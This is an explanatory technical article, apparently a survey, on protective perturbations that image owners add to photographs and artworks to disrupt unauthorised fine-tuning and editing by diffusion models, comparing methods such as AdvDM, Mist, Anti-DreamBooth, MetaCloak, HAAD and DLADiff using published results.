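# Using diffusion models to protect images from unauthorised AI training and editing

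## Diffusion models, image editing and protective perturbations

A protective perturbation is a small, nearly invisible change that a person makes to an image's pixels before publishing it, to disrupt its later use by an AI model. Protections against image generators date from about 2023, when free text-to-image models had begun to let anyone with a good graphics card produce convincing pictures of a stranger. Most of these protections, and many of the methods for removing them, rely on diffusion models, the family of generators that includes Stable Diffusion.

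If a woman posts twenty photographs of herself, a stranger could download them and use them to fine-tune an image generator, which means continuing its training on her photographs until it produces new pictures of her in scenes that never happened. He could also use an editing model to change her clothes or surroundings in a single photograph, or add all twenty to the training data of a face classifier, a network that identifies people by their faces. The woman is the image owner and the stranger is the unauthorised user. The same terms apply to an artist and whoever trains a model on the artist's paintings.

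Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, follow a posted portrait through much the same series of misuses. They stress that the owner is at a disadvantage because, once she releases the file, an unauthorised user can compress it, restore it or apply a deliberate countermeasure, and she cannot adjust her protection in response.

### How a diffusion model learns to remove noise

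A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step, so its training needs a supply of noisy pictures. The forward process provides them. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, rescaled pixel values from the usual 0–255 to a range of −1 to 1 and blended each image with random noise:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the original image and ε is noise of the same size, with every value drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. The timestep t runs from 1 to 1,000, and αₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. Ho and colleagues write this quantity with a bar over the α. When αₜ is 0.64, the noisy image is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. A pixel with an original value of 0.5 and a noise value of −1 becomes 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2.

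The denoiser is the network that receives xₜ and t and predicts the noise. Its training loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, timesteps and draws of noise:

L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the denoiser with weights θ. One training step draws an image, a timestep and some noise, blends them, asks for a prediction and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. The full theory calls for weighting the timesteps unequally. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights and got better pictures: on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the FID fell from 13.51 to 3.17. FID is a distance between two sets of images, and a higher value means that generated images are less like the reference images.

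*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, because you can solve the blending formula for x₀ if you know xₜ and the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1,000. At each step it subtracts part of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise and moves to the next lower t.

Anyone with the model's weights can compute the loss L and its gradient with respect to the pixels for any photograph, whether or not it was in the training set. Protective perturbations use this gradient, which shows how each small change to the photograph would raise or lower the loss.

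Running hundreds of steps over every pixel takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) therefore moved the whole process into a compressed space. An encoder turns the image x into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent z, and a decoder turns latents back into images. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 × 512 picture becomes a 64 × 64 latent. The forward process and the loss keep their form, with z in place of x. A text prompt enters as vectors that feed into several layers of the denoiser. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model of this kind.

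Rombach and colleagues trained the encoder separately so that many diffusion models could share it. The encoder is an attractive target for image owners because a photograph has to pass through it before the denoiser can be trained on the image or edit it, and because a perturbation that corrupts the latent may also work against other models built on the same encoder.

The denoisers themselves have changed. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor trained with flow matching, which blends image x and noise ε along a straight line, (1 − t) · x + t · ε, and learns to predict the difference ε − x. The editor uses a transformer instead of the convolutional U-Net of earlier models, though it still works on latents produced by an encoder. *Copying As Defense* (2026) lists other recent editors that have switched to transformers, so a protection that relies on the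 internals of a U-Net may not work on them.

### Personalisation and editing

Personalisation means fine-tuning a generator on a few images so that it reproduces one person, object or style. The best-known method is *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022). The user collects three to five photographs and captions each one with a rare word plus the name of a category, such as "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for the rare word. The model is then trained on these pairs with the ordinary denoising loss, and all its layers may change. This alone would make the model start to draw every dog as this dog, so DreamBooth adds a second loss term, computed on pictures of ordinary dogs that the original model generated beforehand. About 1,000 training steps are enough, which took five minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

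Textual inversion, described in *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022), freezes all the generator's weights and learns only the vector for one new word in the prompt, again by minimising the denoising loss over three to five images. When Ruiz and colleagues asked people which method reproduced the subject more faithfully, 68% of the answers favoured DreamBooth and 22% favoured textual inversion.

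LoRA falls between these approaches. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept each large weight matrix W fixed and added a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, training only B and A. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank (the shorter dimension of the thin matrices) of 4, this means training 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Hu and colleagues demonstrated the method on language models, and people who personalise image generators have since adopted it widely.

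The unauthorised user minimises the denoising loss on the owner's photographs whichever training method he picks, so anything the owner has added to the photographs directly affects what the model learns.

Editing needs only one image and no training. In *SDEdit* (Meng, He et al., 2021), the user adds an intermediate level of noise to a picture, and a diffusion model then denoises it. The noise removes fine detail but leaves the layout, and the model fills in new detail. With more noise, the result looks more realistic but resembles the input less. For pictures that users had sketched in coloured strokes, Meng and colleagues found that levels between 0.3 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 worked well. A mask can restrict the edit to one region, for instance everything except the face.

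Written instructions make editing easier still. *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) trained a version of Stable Diffusion on more than 450,000 synthetic before-and-after pairs, each with an instruction such as "make it afternoon". At every step, the denoiser receives the latent of the original photograph alongside the noisy latent of the image being generated, and the edit takes seconds. FLUX.1 Kontext can also place the person from one photograph in new scenes, in three to five seconds. That used to require personalisation, so fine-tuning on a person and editing a photograph of them are less distinct than they were when researchers designed the first protections.

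### The perturbation as a constrained optimisation

Write x for the photograph and δ for the perturbation. The owner wants the δ that does the most damage to the unwanted use while staying too small to see:

maximise L(x + δ) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ b for every pixel value i

The bound b is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Papers usually write it as a fraction of 255, so a budget of 8/255 means each red, green and blue value can change by at most 8 levels. L is a loss on the surrogate model. The owner computes the perturbation on this model because she does not know which one the unauthorised user will run.

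She can use the denoising loss itself as L, so that the denoiser predicts badly on her image. Or she can choose a target and minimise the distance to it. *Copying As Defense* describes how PhotoGuard, an early protection against editing, pushes the photograph's latent towards that of a plain mid-grey image. Other methods listed in *DiE-VL* (2026) act on the first few denoising steps.

The formula fits editing well because the editor's weights are fixed. It fits training less well because the weights of a generator or classifier change as it trains on the protected photographs, so the owner has to choose δ to account for the whole training run. For classifiers, the aim is an unlearnable example, a training image altered so that a classifier trained on it performs badly on unaltered images.

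The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it as a method of attack, for someone who wants to make a classifier err. An image owner runs the same procedure for her own ends:

1. Start from the photograph, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Feed the current version to the surrogate and compute the loss.
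3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move each value by a fixed step, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
5. Project: bring any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value.
6. Return to the second step, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Suppose one pixel has a red value of 120, the budget is 8/255 and the step is 3 levels. The budget allows values from 112 to 128.

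| Round | Sign of the gradient | After the move | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 123 | 123 |
| 2 | + | 126 | 126 |
| 3 | + | 129 | 128 |
| 4 | − | 125 | 125 |
| 5 | + | 128 | 128 |

In the third round, the move takes the pixel to 129, one level past the limit, and the projection brings it back to 128. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) gives the rule as a formula, which here is min(128, max(112, 129)) = 128. The sign can flip in the fourth round because the gradient depends on all the pixels, and the others have changed too. Changing one pixel by eight levels would achieve nothing, but a 512 × 512 colour picture has 786,432 colour values, and the procedure pushes each of them in the direction that raises the loss, so the small effects add up.

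To test how good a solution this procedure finds, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, which they took as a sign that no other gradient-based method would do much better. However, their networks were small image classifiers, and a diffusion model's loss is noisier because it depends on a random timestep and random noise.

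Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation*, report that designers of protections handle that randomness by drawing new timesteps during optimisation. Several groups in their survey found that some timesteps matter more than others, and that low ones often contribute most. This may be because the noise at higher timesteps is much larger than the perturbation. On the scale from −1 to 1, a change of 8 levels is about 0.063. At αₜ = 0.64, the forward process shrinks it to 0.05 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, twelve times as large. Latent diffusion makes protection easier because the image is encoded before noise is added, and a small change in pixels can make a large change in the latent. Peng and colleagues cite work that found the encoder to be the weak point and direct attacks on the denoiser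 to be ineffective, even when larger perturbations were allowed.

### Surviving compression and cropping

A perturbation computed for one exact grid of pixels is fragile. Social networks compress and resize what people upload, and users crop it. The remedy is to optimise over random transformations, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced for classifiers:

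maximise the average of L(g(x + δ)) over random transformations g

In each round, the owner applies new randomly chosen transformations, such as a crop and a slight blur, to the current image, computes the loss on the result and follows the gradient back through the transformations to the original pixels. Over many rounds, this keeps the changes that help under most transformations, because those that help under only one crop cancel out. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so programmers replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation.

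Athalye and colleagues tested 1,000 photographs, each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness change and noise. In 96.4% of these tests, the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen. They also printed a plastic turtle whose surface pattern made the classifier label it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

Protecting an image against a wider range of transformations requires a larger perturbation, so if the owner keeps the perturbation within a fixed size, covering more transformations weakens the protection against each one. The method also prepares the image only for the kinds of transformation she thought to include. She can easily foresee compression, but she is unlikely to have foreseen a countermeasure invented two years after she posted the photograph.

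### Measuring visibility and effect

The budget limits the change to each pixel value but does not measure how different the whole image looks. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures the difference between two images in decibels, and a higher value means they are closer. For 8-bit images it equals 20 · log₁₀(255 / e), where e is the root-mean-square difference in pixel levels. If every value changes by the full 8/255 budget, PSNR is about 30 dB; at 16/255 it is about 24 dB. LPIPS compares images using features that a neural network has learned, and a lower value means they are closer. It matches human judgement better than PSNR, which gives equal changes the same score whether they are in a clear sky, where people notice them, or in foliage, where they do not.

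Batifol and colleagues passed 4,096 photographs through several encoders and their matching decoders without editing them. The reconstructed images had a PSNR of 25.0 dB for Stable Diffusion and 31.1 dB for the newer FLUX model. Stable Diffusion's own compression therefore changes an image's pixels more than a full 8/255 perturbation does, which means the perturbation is effective because of its pattern rather than its size.

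Effectiveness is harder to measure because it depends on the threat. Peng and colleagues define it as the quality of what an unauthorised user gets from the unprotected images minus the quality of what they get from the protected ones. After personalisation, quality might mean how well a face-recognition system matches the generated faces to the real person, or a low FID. For a classifier, it is accuracy on unaltered photographs. An editor gives different results on different runs, so a fair test of editing has to separate the perturbation's effect from random variation. *SPIN* (2026) does this by editing the clean and protected photographs with the same instruction and the same random noise, using random seeds that were not used to compute the perturbation. Peng and colleagues also measure robustness, as how much effectiveness a countermeasure removes, and the time and memory needed to compute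 a perturbation.

A perturbation's visibility and effectiveness need to be judged together. Painting the whole photograph grey would defeat every editor but leave the owner with nothing to post, while leaving it unchanged would add no visible distortion but give no protection. If one method is tested with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and its rival with 8/255, the first may perform better only because it distorts the image more.

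### Surrogate, generator and purifier

A pre-trained diffusion model can have three roles in this work. As a surrogate, it supplies the loss and gradients for the procedure above. If the unauthorised user runs the same model on which the owner computed the perturbation, the owner has worked in the white-box setting, with access to that model's weights and gradients. Usually the owner has no such access to the user's model. This is the black-box setting, where protection depends on transfer, the extent to which a perturbation computed on one model works on another. Attackers value black-box methods because they require little knowledge of the target model. Image owners, as Zhang and colleagues point out, have to work in the black-box setting because they can rarely inspect the system that will process their photographs.

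A diffusion model can also generate the perturbation. Projected gradient descent starts from scratch for every photograph and runs the surrogate many times. A generator trained to produce good perturbations can make one for a new photograph without that search.

Diffusion models can also be used for purification, which means processing a protected image to remove the perturbation while keeping the content. This works much like the editing method of Meng and colleagues. The user adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, and the model then removes the noise, producing a natural-looking picture without the perturbation. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) notes that purification can weaken a protection without changing the model that the unauthorised user intends to run. Researchers use purification to test protections, and an unauthorised user can run the same software.

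*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) combines these jobs in a single training loop. A diffusion model first learns to imitate perturbations produced by a slow optimisation. At that stage, its perturbations protect images much less well than the originals. The model then trains further on its own output. Each step adds a new perturbation to a photograph, applies a randomly chosen purification, and uses the surrogate's loss on the result as the reward, so the model is rewarded only for protection that survives purification.

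## Perturbations that disrupt fine-tuning on a person's photographs

To personalise a generator, a user trains it to predict the noise added to someone's photographs. Since 2023, researchers have proposed many perturbations to disrupt this training. Nearly all of these methods use projected gradient descent on a surrogate model, but they differ in which loss they optimise and in whether the surrogate's weights change during the optimisation.

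### The encoder objective and the denoiser objective

During personalisation a photograph passes first through the encoder and then, with noise added, through the denoiser. The owner can aim at either network, and Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, write out the two losses that most methods share. Against the encoder, the owner picks a target picture y and moves her photograph's latent towards the latent of y:

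minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖² over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ b for every pixel value i

Here E is the encoder. A person looking at the protected file still sees the portrait, but the denoiser trains on a latent that resembles y. The owner can also push the latent away from its true value without choosing a target, by maximising ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖². This optimisation has to start from a random δ within the budget, because at δ = 0 the distance and its gradient are both zero.

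Against the denoiser, the owner raises the training loss itself:

maximise the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t)‖² over δ, where zₜ = √αₜ · E(x + δ) + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The average is over timesteps and draws of noise, and the budget is the same. The unauthorised user adjusts the weights θ to lower this quantity, and the owner adjusts δ to raise it. The owner's gradient has to pass back through the encoder to reach the pixels, so a perturbation aimed at the denoiser can succeed by corrupting the latent, regardless of how the denoiser would have handled an uncorrupted one.

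### AdvDM and Mist

*Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first protection of this kind, AdvDM, which was designed for painters. Liang and colleagues reasoned that a model will learn little from an improbable picture, so δ should minimise the probability that the model assigns to x + δ. Nobody can compute that probability directly, because it sums over every possible sequence of noisy pictures leading to the image. AdvDM instead maximises the training loss, which is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of the probability. Raising an upper bound need not raise the quantity beneath it, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works. AdvDM takes 40 gradient steps of 1/255, each with a new timestep and new noise, within a total budget of 8/255.

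Liang and colleagues tested AdvDM on textual inversion, which learns one new word without changing the generator's weights. They split photographs of cats, sheep and aeroplanes into groups of five, learned a word from each group and generated 50 pictures per word. For aeroplanes, protection raised the FID from 39 to 170. They also varied the budget in a smaller run with 100 aeroplane photographs. Precision in the table measures how many generated pictures resemble the reference set.

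| Budget | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.0 | 0.659 |
| 2/255 | 54.5 | 0.295 |
| 4/255 | 116.8 | 0.090 |
| 8/255 | 186.1 | 0.037 |
| 16/255 | 217.1 | 0.015 |
| 32/255 | 240.3 | 0.001 |

Most of the gain comes between 2/255 and 8/255. More rounds also help but take longer. Ten rounds took 1.8 seconds per image and gave an FID of 123, while 1,000 rounds took 167 seconds and gave 212. These scores are now of historical interest because they come from a 2022 latent diffusion model and 256 × 256 pixel images. Textual inversion is also an easy case for the owner, because the user keeps the same model weights that she computes the perturbation against.

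Liang and Wu then combined the two objectives in *Mist* (2023), as a weighted sum of the denoising loss and the distance to a target latent. Peng and colleagues report that the choice of target picture matters a great deal, and that high-contrast patterns with sharp edges work best. Liang and Wu tested Mist on textual inversion, with 6,000 training steps, and on DreamBooth, with up to 2,000 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.4. At a budget of 17/255, about twice AdvDM's, Mist was the only method in its comparison that still worked after cropping and resizing, though the evidence was sample images for readers to judge by eye.

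### Anti-DreamBooth: anticipating the training run

DreamBooth changes the generator's weights, so a perturbation fitted to the original weights may lose its effect as training goes on. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, wrote the owner's problem as two nested ones:

choose δ to minimise Q(θ*), where θ* are the weights that minimise the DreamBooth loss on x + δ

Q is the quality and likeness of the pictures the personalised model produces. It has no agreed formula, because a picture can fail by being badly distorted, showing no recognisable person or showing the wrong one. Even with a formula, the owner would have to differentiate through a whole training run and then a long chain of denoising steps. Le and colleagues therefore replaced Q with the ordinary denoising loss and approximated the training run in two ways.

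In the simpler approximation, fully trained surrogate guidance (FSMG), the owner fine-tunes a surrogate on clean photographs of herself, freezes it and computes the perturbation against it. The other, alternating surrogate and perturbation learning (ASPL), keeps the surrogate moving:

1. Copy the current surrogate and fine-tune the copy on clean photographs that the owner has kept private.
2. Use the copy to run projected gradient descent on the photographs she means to publish, raising their denoising loss.
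3. Fine-tune the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed photographs.
4. Return to the first step with the updated surrogate.

The third step simulates the unauthorised user's fine-tuning. By the next round, the surrogate has partly adapted to the existing perturbation, so the owner has to find changes that still disrupt the adapted model.

The owner of the photographs also has to guess how someone else will fine-tune a model on them. In what Le and colleagues call the convenient setting, she knows the base model, the training prompt and the rare word that will stand for her. They considered this realistic in March 2023, because Stable Diffusion was the only high-quality generator with public weights and most people kept the default word, "sks", from the DreamBooth code. People may still keep the defaults, but they now have many more generators to choose from. Le and colleagues report that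 the protection also held when the model, the word or the prompt differed from the owner's guess.

### The encoder as the weaker part

All this is slow. Xue and colleagues measured about 65 seconds and 16 gigabytes of graphics memory for AdvDM to protect one 512 × 512 picture in 100 rounds. The cost lies in the gradient, which by the chain rule is a product of three factors:

(error in the predicted noise) × (change in the prediction per change in zₜ) × (change in zₜ per change in x)

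The middle factor requires a backward pass through the denoiser, by far the larger network. Xue and colleagues omitted this factor, using an approximation called score distillation sampling (SDS) that other researchers had introduced for generating 3D objects from text. The denoiser then runs only forwards, and its prediction error goes straight to the encoder. This cut the time to about 30 seconds and memory to 8 gigabytes. Protection hardly changed. When they lightly edited the protected pictures, the FID was 252 with the full gradient and 243 with SDS, compared with 62 for unprotected pictures.

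The owner can drop the denoiser's share of the gradient with little loss, so the denoiser was probably contributing little. Xue and colleagues checked this in several other ways. After rescaling pixels and latents to a common range, they found that protection could change the latent ten times as much as the pixels. When they passed protected pictures through the encoder and decoder without denoising, the results already showed the blur or false pattern seen in the edited pictures. The denoiser still predicted the noise sensibly when they perturbed the latent directly, with a limit nearly ten times the pixel budget. They also attacked a diffusion model that works on pixels and has no encoder, and the attack failed at 16/255. They suggest that the denoiser resists these attacks because its input always contains fresh random noise.

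In these tests, however, the denoiser's weights were fixed. Fine-tuning with DreamBooth changes them, and a denoiser that resists a perturbation when its weights are fixed may still learn badly from perturbed pictures.

### MetaCloak and ACE

MetaCloak, from 2024, builds on Anti-DreamBooth. According to Peng and colleagues, its designers argued that Anti-DreamBooth's alternating scheme was a hand-made heuristic that found weaker perturbations than it could have, and that ordinary image processing removed much of their effect. MetaCloak uses several surrogate models, so the perturbation depends less on the details of any one. In each round, it judges a perturbation by its effect on the surrogate after several more training steps. It also applies random transformations to the protected picture during the optimisation, as Athalye and colleagues did to make perturbations survive rotation and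 rescaling.

ACE, also from 2024, uses a target, as Mist does, but is based on a closer analysis of what a model learns from protected pictures. A perturbation adds an error to the denoiser's predictions, and during fine-tuning the denoiser learns a bias that compensates for it. When the user later generates a picture from pure noise, there is no perturbation to compensate for, so the bias spoils the result. ACE reports that this bias took a different pattern for each image. Over a set of twenty photographs, different patterns may partly cancel out. ACE therefore optimises every picture towards one shared target, so that the model learns the same bias from each photograph.

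Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) point out in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* that using a shared target pattern can leave visible traces of it in the protected photographs, and that a skilled user might study these traces and work out how to remove them.

### Raising the loss or lowering it

An owner can disrupt training with a perturbation that either raises or lowers the model's loss, and researchers tried both on classifiers before applying them to generators. If the perturbation raises the loss, the model fits the perturbation during training and learns false features along with the true ones. An error-minimising perturbation lowers the loss, so the model learns little from the photograph because its weights barely change when it makes almost no errors.

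Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples for Diffusion Models*, carried this work over to diffusion models. They took the name from the classifier research but chose to raise the loss:

maximise over δ the minimum over θ of the denoising loss on x + δ

They looked for the perturbation that leaves the loss highest even after the model has trained as well as it can. Like Le and colleagues, they alternated between training the model and updating the perturbation. In an enhanced version, they also sampled timesteps with probability proportional to √αₜ · √(αₜ₋₁ − αₜ). The first factor is the share of the perturbation that survives at timestep t, and the second is the amount of noise the forward process adds at that step.

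For their main test, Zhao and colleagues trained diffusion models from scratch on the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, without an encoder. The table gives the FID of the generated images.

| Training pictures | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Random noise | 31.5 | 65.1 |
| AdvDM | 34.0 | 79.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues, basic | 56.5 | 106.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues, enhanced | 60.8 | 112.7 |

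At 16/255, AdvDM did barely better than random noise. That agrees with Xue and colleagues, since a perturbation that ignores the training run can do little without an encoder to corrupt. The perturbations that took the training run into account nearly doubled the FID, so a denoiser is easier to disrupt while it is learning than afterwards. Computing these perturbations took 100 rounds of 1,000 training steps each, whereas Zhao and colleagues used 40 rounds of 20 steps for Stable Diffusion.

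They also tested protecting only some of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. When they protected two classes, the FID rose from 8.6 to 58.2 for those two and from 4.3 to 7.8 for the other eight. The model still learned the unprotected classes well, so one owner's perturbations give little protection to other people's pictures.

Xue and colleagues also reversed the sign of each step in their shortcut on latent diffusion models, so that the perturbation lowered the model's loss instead of raising it. Their explanation for why this protects a photograph is that a lower loss brings the noisy photograph closer to the distribution the model has learned. If the model had memorised its training pictures, the easiest way to get closer to all of them would be to move towards their average, which is a blur. Edits of the protected photographs came out blurred. The perturbations were also much less conspicuous,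 because they tended to follow edges already in the picture. In a survey, 53 people ranked protected pictures by how natural they looked. This version scored 4.55 out of 5, while the best of the established methods, AdvDM, scored 2.94.

There is little evidence, though, that lowering the loss works well against personalisation. In their summary of textual inversion results, Xue and colleagues gave one star out of three to this approach and three stars to the same method with the loss raised. They did not test DreamBooth. An owner worried about fine-tuning has better reason to raise the loss, even though this makes the perturbation more visible.

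### Eight methods on the same photographs

Most of these scores come from the methods' designers, who each used their own budget, photographs and training settings. Ye, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, tested eight methods with the same procedure. They used eight pictures of each of 50 people from VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs, and eight pictures by each of 50 artists from WikiArt. In each set of eight, they protected four pictures and kept four clean as references. They applied the protection at budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16/255 with a step of 1/255, fine-tuned a model on the protected pictures with DreamBooth and scored the images it generated.

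The comparison also included PhotoGuard, the early protection against editing, and SimAC, a refinement of Anti-DreamBooth. According to Peng and colleagues, SimAC concentrates on the timesteps where a perturbation has the most effect and adds a second loss on features inside the denoiser.

In the table, a higher PSNR means a less visible perturbation, and a higher FID means stronger protection. The last column gives CLIP-IQAC, a measure of how well the generated faces match the prompt, averaged over the four budgets. A lower CLIP-IQAC means stronger protection.

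| Method | PSNR, faces, 4/255 | PSNR, faces, 16/255 | FID, faces, 4/255 | FID, faces, 16/255 | FID, paintings, overall | Prompt match, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | – | – | 200 | 200 | 321 | 0.27 |
| AdvDM | 40.7 | 27.9 | 270 | 403 | 379 | −0.32 |
| FSMG | 38.6 | 29.0 | 280 | 362 | 379 | −0.31 |
| ASPL | 38.4 | 27.1 | 289 | 417 | 393 | −0.41 |
| Mist | 40.3 | 27.4 | 285 | 439 | 411 | −0.16 |
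| PhotoGuard | 40.1 | 27.2 | 266 | 422 | 406 | −0.11 |
| SDS | 40.1 | 27.2 | 277 | 443 | 414 | −0.14 |
| MetaCloak | 41.5 | 27.5 | 275 | 449 | 395 | −0.37 |
| SimAC | 39.2 | 28.1 | 324 | 393 | 410 | −0.41 |

The ranking depends on the perturbation budget. At 4/255, where the changes are hardest to see, SimAC raised the FID for faces far more than any other method, though its perturbations were slightly more visible than most. At 16/255, MetaCloak came first and SimAC came second to last. FSMG, the version of Anti-DreamBooth with a frozen surrogate, had the least visible perturbations at 16/255 and the weakest effect.

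The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. Averaged over the four budgets, Mist had the second-highest FID for faces, yet its generated pictures matched the prompt better than those of five other methods. PhotoGuard and SDS show the same pattern. An owner who wants any generated picture of her to look damaged may therefore choose a different method from one who mainly wants to stop the model producing a good picture of a person on request. The gaps were smaller for paintings, partly because their FID was already 321 without protection.

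Results also varied a good deal from person to person within each method. Ye and colleagues attribute this mainly to DreamBooth's sensitivity to its training photographs. It reproduced a person's pictures more faithfully when they were more alike. An average over 50 people is therefore a poor guide to how well any one of them is protected.

FIDs from different papers cannot be compared directly, because the measure runs high when there are few pictures to compare. An FID of 200 for unprotected photographs therefore does not necessarily mean that DreamBooth had already failed. *DLADiff* (Jia, Miao and colleagues, 2025) pooled 200 reference photographs and 1,000 generated ones from many people, and reported an FID of 63 for unprotected photographs from the same collection.

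### HAAD: the middle of the denoiser

Xu and colleagues shifted the attack to features inside the denoiser. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion use a type of denoiser called a U-Net, which shrinks the latent through a series of layers and then enlarges it. The middle block holds the most compressed features, called the h-space. Changing these features affects what a picture shows, such as an expression or the shape of a face, more than its fine texture. Xu and colleagues expected that a perturbation fitted to this block would damage the person's identity in generated images even under a very tight limit on pixel changes.

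Their method, HAAD, freezes all of the generator except its middle block. At each of 250 steps, it updates the block's weights to lower the denoising loss on the current protected photograph, and updates the perturbation to raise that loss. A variant, HAAD-KV, updates only the key and value matrices in the block's cross-attention layers, where the denoiser relates the prompt's words to parts of the picture. Those matrices change a lot during personalisation because they tie the new word to the person. HAAD-KV trains 5 million weights, compared with 97 million for HAAD.

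Xu and colleagues protected 20 photographs of each of ten celebrities with perturbations of size 4/255, computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and then personalised a model using DreamBooth combined with LoRA. The identity score below is the similarity between generated and real faces, measured with a face-recognition network.

| Protection | Identity score (lower is better) | No face detected |
|---|---|---|
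| None | 0.690 | 0.5% |
| AdvDM | 0.763 | 0.5% |
| ACE | 0.608 | 1.5% |
| CAAT | 0.555 | 8.0% |
| HAAD | 0.518 | 8.5% |
| HAAD-KV | 0.508 | 10.0% |

CAAT is an earlier method that trains the cross-attention layers throughout the denoiser. AdvDM left the generated faces here slightly closer to the real person than no protection did, although it had more than doubled the FID at this budget in its own 2023 test on textual inversion. HAAD-KV has the best scores in the table, but 90% of the generated pictures still contained a detectable face, and the likeness was weaker but still present. At a budget of 8/255, the identity score fell to 0.438 and the share of pictures without a face rose to 18%.

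The perturbations transferred well among the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer, so it lacks the U-Net middle block that the perturbations target. Xu and colleagues saw some damage to faces and paintings with that model too, but they describe the test as preliminary and inconclusive.

### DLADiff: personalisation without fine-tuning

Tools such as IP-Adapter FaceID and InstantID can generate images of a person from a single photograph, without fine-tuning. A face-recognition network turns the photograph into an identity embedding, a list of numbers that describes the face, and extra cross-attention layers feed the embedding to the denoiser. No weights change, so there is no training for a perturbation designed to mislead training to disrupt.

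Jia and colleagues tested four protections against fine-tuning, including Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on FaceID and InstantID. The protections barely affected the face-recognition networks, which gave protected and original celebrity photographs similarity scores of 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. The generated faces scored about 0.41 for FaceID and 0.61 for InstantID, with almost no difference between protections.

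DLADiff adds two perturbations, one after the other. The first, with a budget of 7/255, is meant to disrupt fine-tuning and uses two surrogate models. One is fine-tuned beforehand on clean photographs of the person and then frozen. Its attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the picture responds to the word that stands for the person, pick out the eyes, nose and mouth. The other surrogate starts from the public weights. In each round, the owner changes the photograph to make this surrogate's attention maps differ as much as possible from the frozen one's, changes it again to raise the denoising loss, and then trains the unfrozen surrogate on the result.

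The other perturbation covers only the face, with a budget of 11/255. Optimising it is simpler than optimising against fine-tuning because the face-recognition networks are fixed. Projected gradient descent lowers the similarity between the protected and original faces, summed over several networks so that the result does not depend on one of them. This perturbation is optimised second because optimising against fine-tuning afterwards could erase it. Where both perturbations reach their limits, a pixel value in the face can change by 18 levels, though the average PSNR of 35 dB was similar to that of the other methods.

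Against the single-photograph tools the effect was large. For the celebrity photographs, the identity score of generated faces fell to 0.04 with FaceID and 0.05 with InstantID. Against DreamBooth, the outcome depended on the photographs and on the prompt:

| Photographs and prompt | Unprotected | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth | DLADiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, same prompt as in optimisation | 0.580 | 0.516 | 0.452 | 0.096 |
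| Celebrities, different prompt | 0.364 | 0.368 | 0.328 | 0.264 |
| VGGFace2, same prompt as in optimisation | 0.521 | 0.268 | 0.300 | 0.263 |
| VGGFace2, different prompt | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.265 | 0.310 |

The figures are identity scores, so lower is better for the owner. DLADiff has a wide lead only in the first row. An owner cannot control what prompt the user types, and when the user asked for "a dslr portrait" of the person instead of "a photo", much of that lead disappeared. On VGGFace2, both older methods then did better than DLADiff.

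The tests without fine-tuning covered two tools that represent the person using only a face-recognition network. Jia and colleagues mention newer tools, including PhotoMaker and PuLID, that combine such a network with CLIP, a general-purpose image encoder. A perturbation that disrupts the face-recognition network may still let CLIP produce a usable description of the person.

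## How Glaze and Nightshade protect artworks

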